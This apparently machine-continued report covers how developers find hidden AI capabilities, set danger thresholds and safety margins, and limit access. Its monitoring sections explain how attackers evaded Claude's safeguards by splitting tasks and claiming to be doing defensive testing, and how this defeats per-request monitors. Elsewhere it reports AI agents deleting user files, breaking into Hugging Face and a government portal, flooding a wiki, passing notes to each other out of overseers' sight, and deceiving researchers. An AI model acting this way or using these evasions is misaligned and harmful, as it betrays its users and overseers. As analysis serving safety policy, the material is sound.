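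OpenAI searches for unexpected misbehaviour by looking for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. Reasoning models review past conversations, assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, and group the results into themes. Conversations with such a change were about twice as likely to contain the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI was looking for. This is a modest improvement, because if one conversation in 10,000 contains a problem, a reviewer would still have to read about 5,000 of the selected ones to find it. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It is also badly suited to finding dangerous abilities, since an attacker who gets a working exploit has no reason to be upset.

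False alarms are a problem for every monitor of this kind because serious attacks are rare. Suppose ten sessions in a million are serious attacks, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are real. An automatic system can narrow the search, but people still have to investigate what it finds.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

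Threat-intelligence teams do this investigating by starting from a suspicious account, connecting it with others, and working out who is behind the activity and what they are after. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious activity on its coding tool, Claude Code. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

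The attackers chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code that searched networks for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several a second. The model made mistakes, such as inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret.

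Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, and in that time it banned accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The attackers had broken into a small number of their targets before Anthropic intervened. The company published its findings in November, about two months after it first detected the activity.

Several of these skills were already on developers' lists of dangers. The investigation revealed how much of a real operation the model could carry out with existing skills once somebody had built the right software around it, which testing each skill separately would have missed. The investigation succeeded partly because the attackers used a hosted service, where Anthropic could see their requests and close their accounts.

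### Reports from outside

Bug bounties pay outsiders for finding problems. *Guide AI Behavior and Report Agentic Vulnerabilities with OpenAI Initiatives* (2026), a news summary, describes an OpenAI bounty for outside researchers who report risks from AI agents. A bounty brings in people with unfamiliar skills and gives them a reason to report what they find. It works less well if an ability is worth more to a criminal than to the company, or if the rules reward only the kinds of problem the company has already thought of.

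Other reports come from people who were not looking for anything. In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand, so users mainly discovered how serious a known risk was in practice.

Victims and other outsiders sometimes notice what a model has done before its developer does. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems on July 16, 2026, three days before an alert led OpenAI to identify its own agents as the source. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face's AI was integral to detecting and investigating the attack, though Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible.

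In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history and published a report on September 4. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks (Nolan, 2026).

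### From event to notice

The delay before anyone can respond to an incident has three parts:

$$\text{delay} = (t_{\text{found}} - t_{\text{event}}) + (t_{\text{notice}} - t_{\text{found}}) + (t_{\text{confirmed}} - t_{\text{notice}})$$

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released to parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

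OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That is up to 54 days after the event. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on September 10. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later, and they confirmed the flaw on September 15:

$$54 + 29 + 5 = 88 \text{ days}$$

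The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

The delays in OpenAI's other cases vary widely:

| Incident | Date of event | Found by OpenAI | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files uploaded to public websites | October 2025 and January 2026 | Unclear | September 16, 2026 |
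| Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12 | September 10, to Services Australia |
| Hugging Face break-in | From July 10, 2026 | July 19–20 | July 21 |

OpenAI took nine days to notice the Hugging Face break-in, but it had been missing the signs for longer. An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, and an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage on July 5 did not know about the message board or its significance. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on who must respond to a warning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

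The uploads belong to a group of six incidents that OpenAI published on September 16. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reports that all six came to light during training or evaluation. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but one of the uploads happened the previous October. If both are right, nobody noticed that upload for at least four months.

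*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also set itself deadlines of six business days for publishing straightforward cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. These targets shorten only the second part of the delay, which made up a third of the total in the Medicare case. Complex cases involving third parties, as that one did, will generally be handled more slowly. An analyst quoted by ABC News called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it is internal and voluntary.

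### What each method misses

Nobody seems to have tried all these methods on the same model, so a comparison can only be rough.

| Method | Coverage | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert probing | Deep, but limited to the experts' fields | Few, because experts can check what they find | Days to weeks, before release |
| Automated search | Very broad, but so far only short tasks | Common, especially on hard tasks | Short, before release |
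| Monitoring staff use | Long, realistic tasks, mostly technical | Manageable, because reviewers can ask the user | Weeks to months, often before release |
| Analysis of public use | Very broad, but weak on rare behaviour | Very common without human review | After release |
| Threat intelligence | Skilled misuse on the developer's own service | Few after a full investigation | Usually after attacks begin |
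| Bounties and incident reports | Anything an outsider notices and reports | Varies with the source | Often after harm, by days or months |

A developer with a fixed budget should spend first on methods that work before release, because mistakes at that stage do the least harm. Automated search can produce a long list of possible abilities, experts can examine the most worrying ones, and monitoring employees' use of the model can show what it does over longer tasks. Methods that work after release are still necessary, because attackers will try things that employees would not.

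Most of the later methods don't work on open-weight models. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer has no conversations to analyse or accounts to investigate. The developer can still test its own copy, and outsiders can still report what they find. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities behind the Hugging Face break-in soon. If a skilled group used one of those open-source models to repeat the 2025 espionage campaign, it would leave traces on its victims' networks but none with the model's developer.

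Attackers can also hide from the developer of a hosted model by splitting a harmful task into harmless parts. In the espionage campaign, they gave Claude small technical jobs without the full context and told it that it worked for a legitimate security company doing defensive tests. Suppose a monitor judges each request separately and flags 0.1% of innocent ones. If an attacker divides a break-in into 50 requests that each look innocent, the chance that the monitor flags any of them is

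$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

Fifty ordinary requests from a programmer would have the same chance of setting off the alarm as the attackers' requests, so an alarm would not help distinguish them. The monitor has to assess the requests together, which Anthropic could do because it could link the attackers' accounts. If attackers split the work among several companies' models and use an open-weight model for the most suspicious step, no single developer sees enough of the attack to recognise it.

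## Danger thresholds, safety margins and testing schedules

A developer that cannot rule out a hidden ability still has to decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. Many leading developers make these decisions under an if-then commitment. They name a danger threshold, a level of capability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and promise that if tests show a model near that level, they will have stated safeguards in place before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to a proposal METR made in 2023. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind that September, and METR later counted twelve developers that had published one.

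Anthropic (2026) explained that it wrote its policy for risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what a company should do when it does, and promising to do it places little burden on the company if the danger never comes.

The promise also has to cover what happens if the safeguards are not ready in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Without such a clause, a company could announce that a model had crossed a threshold and continue developing and deploying it.

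OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For hacking, OpenAI defines Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a model reaches High for hacking only if it can automate the work, although it might give human hackers enormous help before then.

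### The margin condition

A model that scores just below a threshold may already be above it. The test may be inaccurate, users may get more out of the model than the testers did, and a stronger version may appear before the next test. A developer can allow for all three by requiring that

$$M \times e \times g \times 2^{\Delta/d} < T$$

Here $M$ is the measured level, $e$ is an allowance for measurement error and $g$ is an allowance for the elicitation gap. $\Delta$ is the number of months until the next test, $d$ is the doubling time and $T$ is the danger threshold.

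Suppose a model has a measured time horizon of 5 hours, and the developer allows a factor of 1.5 for error and 2 for elicitation. The model's true horizon could then be as long as 15 hours on the day of the test. If the next test is six months away, AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking would raise that upper estimate 2.4-fold, to about 36 hours. METR's 3.6-month doubling time for software would raise it 3.2-fold, to about 48 hours. If the danger threshold is 40 hours, the margin is wide enough at the first growth rate but too narrow at the second.

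The developer can also turn the condition round to find the longest safe interval between tests:

$$\Delta_{\max} = d \log_2 \frac{T}{M e g}$$

This gives 6.7 months at the slower pace and 5.1 at the faster one. Testing every five months would therefore be enough in this example, as long as the trend holds.

Testing more often cannot make up for a very inaccurate test. With an error allowance of 5.5, as wide as METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the example could already have a horizon of 55 hours on the day of the test, so the developer would need its safeguards immediately.

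The growth term also assumes steady progress. If the next model in the example jumped seven months ahead of the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did in hacking, six months would bring thirteen months' worth of growth. The result would then be about 102 hours, even at the slower doubling time. To protect against such jumps, a developer would need a margin so wide that it would have to add safeguards several model generations early.

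Multiplying the allowances, however, assumes that everything goes wrong together. If the measurement error and the elicitation gap were independent and equally likely to go either way, their combined allowance would be about 2.2 instead of 3, and the faster case would come to 35 hours, below the threshold. That treatment is reasonable for measurement error, but the elicitation gap nearly always goes in one direction, so the developer should count its allowance in full.

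### How companies set intervals and margins

The early policies measured the interval between tests in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model trained with three times as much compute as its predecessor, using methods three times as efficient, has nine times the effective compute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company at first had to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of other improvements, and to keep a sixfold buffer below each threshold. A model that started with the full buffer could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5.

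In practice, Anthropic could not show that it had the buffer. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques such as letting the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. In one subject, it had not designed the tests to establish a sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

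In October 2024 it extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, writing that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be.

| Policy | When an assessment or report is due | Size of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months of improvements | Sixfold in effective compute |
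| Anthropic, 2024 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements | No fixed figure |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much stronger models | No fixed figure |
| Google, April 2026 | Before the first external release, and again if a later version is materially stronger | Alert thresholds slightly below each critical level |
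| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before release, and during development for Critical | No fixed figure |

One advantage of scheduling tests by effective compute rather than by calendar is that tests automatically become more frequent when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If the pace doubles, to 81-fold a year, the same increase takes less than four months.

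The Anthropic policy of July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, sets a schedule for reports but not for tests. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so its information could be about seven months old when the next report appears. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown nearly fourfold in that time. Two further rules reduce this delay. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

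Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the margin condition. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. The alert is designed to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google can test more often or move the threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. It also accepts that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than its own testers do, which is the reason for the factor $g$. The framework gives no numbers for any of this.

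When a model sets off an alert, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model turns out to be far from that level, the response can include resetting the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google reset the threshold for that reason or because it was convenient. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the April changes overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google may also skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, if its own reviewers consider the remaining risk acceptable.

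Google's April edition added a lower set of "tracked" levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. These give the company something to detect before the worst dangers arrive. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that the April edition was still Google's newest in late September. Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against both the tracked and the higher levels for biological and similar weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a separate section on whether the model recognised those tests or deliberately underperformed in them.

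OpenAI relies partly on automated tests that it can repeat as models change, and it checks that these tests measure the right things. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and establish that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google can similarly consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected.

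### What the European code and California's law require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the most explicit rule on margins. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that build the most advanced models must define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for growth in capabilities after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that users get around. The first two correspond to the growth and elicitation terms in the formula. Developers choose the size of the margin.

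Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market. During development, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a date, an amount of training compute or an expansion of access. They must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. For their most capable models on the market, they must send regulators an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

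California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses its danger thresholds. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, including unreleased models that rules tied to release do not cover.

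The law does not set a danger threshold or a safety margin. A company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This makes companies' promises more credible, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

### The zone of ambiguity

The margin condition assumes that a developer can measure $M$ and knows where $T$ lies on the same scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it could do neither well in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But a model can answer questions about viruses without being much help to someone trying to grow one, so the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either, and Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

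To get better evidence, the company supported an extensive wet-lab trial, a study in which people carry out real laboratory work, but the results remained ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A slow study therefore needs a wider margin, because $\Delta$ has to start on the date of the tested model. If a trial takes nine months and the developer relies on the result for another six, the margin must cover fifteen months of growth. That growth is about ninefold at a doubling time of 4.7 months and eighteenfold at 3.6. Nobody has shown that skill in biology grows at either rate, and the lack of a reliable rate is a reason for caution.

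The delay matters less when a trial finds danger. If an old model helps beginners make something lethal, a stronger successor probably does too. A reassuring result goes out of date much faster, because it applies only to models no more capable than the one tested.

Other thresholds have become just as hard to judge. Earlier that February, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI later reached a similar position on hacking. Its earlier models had been at the High level, but Astra, then an upcoming model, did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI wrote it "cannot rule out" the Critical level.

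When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it turned on the relevant safeguards as a precaution. The uncertainty did more harm to another purpose of the policy. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act too. Saying that a model might have crossed one proved to be a weak argument for asking others to accept burdens.

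### From thresholds to risk reports

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a rewritten third version. It gave two reasons besides the ambiguity. Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness, and some safeguards it expected to need at higher levels were beyond any single company. As an example, it cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

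The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Thresholds remain, but mainly in the recommendations to the industry. At each threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but Anthropic no longer prescribes an exact list of protections. Anthropic publishes its own safety goals in a roadmap and grades itself on them. Its main assessments now appear in risk reports, which have to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

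A threshold rule requires a company to decide whether its model has crossed the threshold, which is hard when the company is unsure what the model can do. A risk report can use probabilities instead. If a company sees a 50% chance that its model could help someone build a weapon, and a 5% chance that a determined user would get past its safeguards, it can multiply the two to estimate a 2.5% chance that such a user gets dangerous help. The report can also account for who has access and how closely the company watches them, which makes it better suited than a threshold rule to a model whose abilities are uncertain. But each added figure is another judgement, and a company under pressure to release a model can adjust any of them.

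Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument in assessing whether the company's models might deliberately cause harm. It defends several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment. Only the claim about covert abilities depends mainly on capability tests. Anthropic lists as one limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

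Even with this approach, Anthropic has struggled to define the threshold for automated AI research, which it acknowledged "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to meet the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that steady overall progress does not count, even if AI help is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Rewriting a threshold as models approach it invites suspicion, although Anthropic did publish each change and its reasons.

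In November the company decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day before that statement, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time, which is the purpose of a safety margin, but nobody can check such a decision against a test score.

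### Whether the new policy is too loose

The original policy required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind, a promise that outsiders could hold it to. The new policy makes no such general promise, but commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

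Neither applies when several companies are close together and some are careless, which may be the normal situation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The promise to delay is therefore weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The provisions that let OpenAI and Google take account of less careful rivals make this worse, since each company could treat the others' lower standards as a reason to lower its own.

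Anthropic replies that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and would strongly consider pausing even where the policy does not require it.

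The argument about competition is strong, but the argument from ambiguity is weaker. A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can adopt a rule of acting as if it had, as Anthropic did with its biology safeguards. Uncertainty about $M$ is a reason for a wider margin, but does not by itself justify giving up a binding promise. A stronger reason to doubt such a promise is that it may require safeguards no company can build alone. A company in that position has to choose between promising to stop, which Anthropic thinks could make the world less safe, and making a promise it might not keep.

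The record since February gives the reply some support. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the external participants in its bug bounty combined. It met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, so a company can act on a goal even when it isn't binding. In November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei also disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. Anthropic made these choices voluntarily, so it can reverse them.

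Anthropic is adding a waiting period, which it describes as experimental. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable. The Frontier Model Forum normally expects close testing to take about 14 days at most, so the first results could arrive before the model is used to develop its successor. A longer investigation, such as a laboratory trial, would not finish in time.

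## Limiting access while a model's abilities are uncertain

A developer often has to decide who may use a model before anyone knows what the model can do. Even then, the developer can count users, cap their usage and close accounts. These controls limit the harm from abilities that testers missed as well as from those they found, and the developer can combine them with a test result to roughly estimate the remaining risk.

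### A bound on harmful successes

Suppose people make $N$ attempts at a dangerous task, safeguards block a share $b$ of them, and each attempt that gets through succeeds with a probability of at most $p_{\max}$. Then

$$\text{expected harmful successes} \le N \times p_{\max} \times (1 - b)$$

By the 3/n rule, 10,000 test attempts without a success give a $p_{\max}$ of about 0.0003.

| Attempts | Share blocked | Upper limit on expected successes |
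|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | None | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 3 |
| 10,000 | None | 3 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.03 |

A developer with no blocking system can keep the expected number of successful attempts as low as a developer that blocks 99% of attempts, by allowing a hundredth as many. If either control alone leaves an average of 3 successes, the chance of at least one is about 95%, which is not reassuring if a single success would be a catastrophe. Using both controls lowers that chance to about 3%.

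A developer that has run no tests has to set $p_{\max}$ to 1. Even then, if 99% of attempts are blocked, 100 attempts should produce no more than one success on average.

The bound can fail if attackers differ from testers. People who get past a filter are probably more skilled than average, so their success rate may be higher than the rate measured in testing. The developer also can't know in advance how many attempts will be hostile. It can use the total number of attempts as an upper limit, but for a popular product that number is very large.

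### The controls

Each control affects a different part of the bound and fails in a different way.

| Control | Effect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number and identity of users | Fewer attempts, especially hostile ones | Stolen accounts, dishonest applicants |
| Tools and permissions | Lower chance of success | Users connect tools of their own |
| Volume of use | Fewer attempts per user | Attackers open many accounts |
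| Blocking risky requests | Fewer attempts reach the model | One bypass works for everyone |
| Limits on internal use | Fewer chances for accidents and insiders | Faulty isolation |
| Protection of the weights | Keeps the other controls in force | Theft, or copying through the model's answers |
| Ability to withdraw access | Stops further attempts | Late detection |

Withdrawing access helps more the sooner the developer notices a problem. If hostile users make 10,000 unblocked attempts a day, the upper limit in this example grows by 3 a day until the developer cuts them off.

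Someone who steals a model's weights escapes almost every control, because they can run the model without a user limit, a filter or an off switch. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

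Blocking has a weakness that a cap on users does not. If somebody publishes a method that always gets past the filter, $b$ falls to zero for everyone who uses it. In the first example, a million attempts would then have an upper limit of 300 successes instead of 3, while the developer that allowed only 10,000 attempts would still have a limit of 3. If only a share $s$ of attempts use the method, the share reaching the model is

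$$s + (1 - s)(1 - b)$$

With 99% blocking, the upper limit doubles to about 6 if one attempt in a hundred uses the bypass, and rises to about 33 if one in ten does. A developer that is very unsure of a model's abilities should therefore not rely on blocking alone.

### Staged release and precaution

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full model out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had already trained and published a model of the same size. The delays gave researchers time to study each version, but OpenAI could not take a version back once it had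 published the weights.

Developers have since turned to widening access to models on their own servers, which they can reverse. If $n$ attempts under given conditions produce no harmful success, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit for the next $m$ attempts under the same conditions:

$$\text{expected harmful successes} \le \frac{3m}{n}$$

The limit is therefore 3 if total use doubles and 0.3 if it grows by a tenth. These limits hold only if the developer would notice a success and the new users resemble the old ones, and neither is certain.

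Developers have also turned on safeguards before showing that a model needs them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections to stop it from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security for its weights. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold but could no longer rule it out. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. By December, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025), the company was planning as though new models in general could pose a high risk.

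If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, safeguards are worth having whenever the harm they would prevent if the ability is real is more than ten times as great as their drawbacks. The developer can also easily remove them if later tests show that the model lacks the ability.

### Limits inside the company

Employees are a model's first users, and the model may have access to the company's systems. Early results from the training of Claude Mythos Preview suggested very strong general abilities. For the first time, Anthropic delayed wide internal use of an early version for a 24-hour review, to check that it would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24, 2026.

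The review examined the model's behavior, not its capabilities, and later incidents in internal use show that a day is too short to catch rare problems. It can catch frequent misbehavior before thousands of people connect the model to their work, but the developer still needs to limit the model's permissions afterwards.

OpenAI restricted internal use of its models after they broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened the safeguards.

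A developer can also decide not to release a finished model. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Shelving a model keeps it from outside users unless someone steals the weights, but it does not reduce the risk from internal use, so a developer also needs to limit internal use of a model with these faults.

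### Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public, largely because of the model's hacking ability, although the company's own policy did not require this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the limited access it announced instead on April 7. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received the model for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's terms restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity, and the company promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

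Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to give defenders time to repair software before attackers had a similar model. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing such dangers, expected other companies to release comparable models in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them, which people still had to do. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received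 access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Choosing partners one by one became impractical as more organisations asked to join. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the rules:

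| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

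Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized level, where Anthropic reviews new applicants together with the US government.

Access levels that permit riskier work are open to fewer people and require more evidence from them. Individuals must show government ID. Applicants for Red Team access need evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and their organisations must carry out background checks. Organisations must replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief could use a stolen one. Some uses are banned at every level, including extortion and mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps records of most members' use and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

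These rules reduce hostile attempts but can't eliminate them. A dishonest employee at an approved company would pass most of the checks. Approved users' accounts are also the most worth stealing, because Anthropic gives them the permissions attackers most want.

### Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, and the public received Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but additional blocking for hacking, biology and chemistry. For hacking, the system works as follows:

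1. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange.
2. It passes suspicious exchanges to a separate AI model, which decides, taking the probe's verdict into account, whether to block them.
3. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal, unless they have set up the same fallback.

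The fallback suits a model whose abilities are uncertain because, when it works, a user who asks about hacking gets only the help that Opus 4.8 could already give, however strong the new model turns out to be. An honest user still gets a useful answer.

When Anthropic ran the ExploitBench hacking test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. The true miss rate could still be nearly 2%, because three misses are too few to estimate it precisely. ExploitBench also does not disguise its tasks, whereas an attacker would.

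Anthropic therefore paid people to try to get round the blocking. A bypass, or jailbreak, may work for a single task, or it may be universal and unlock most hacking tasks at once. In a public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found two bypasses for individual tasks but no universal one. They could not automate their attacks on a large scale or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. An automated attacker that could start again when blocked completed 5% of a set of short tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 under its ordinary safeguards.

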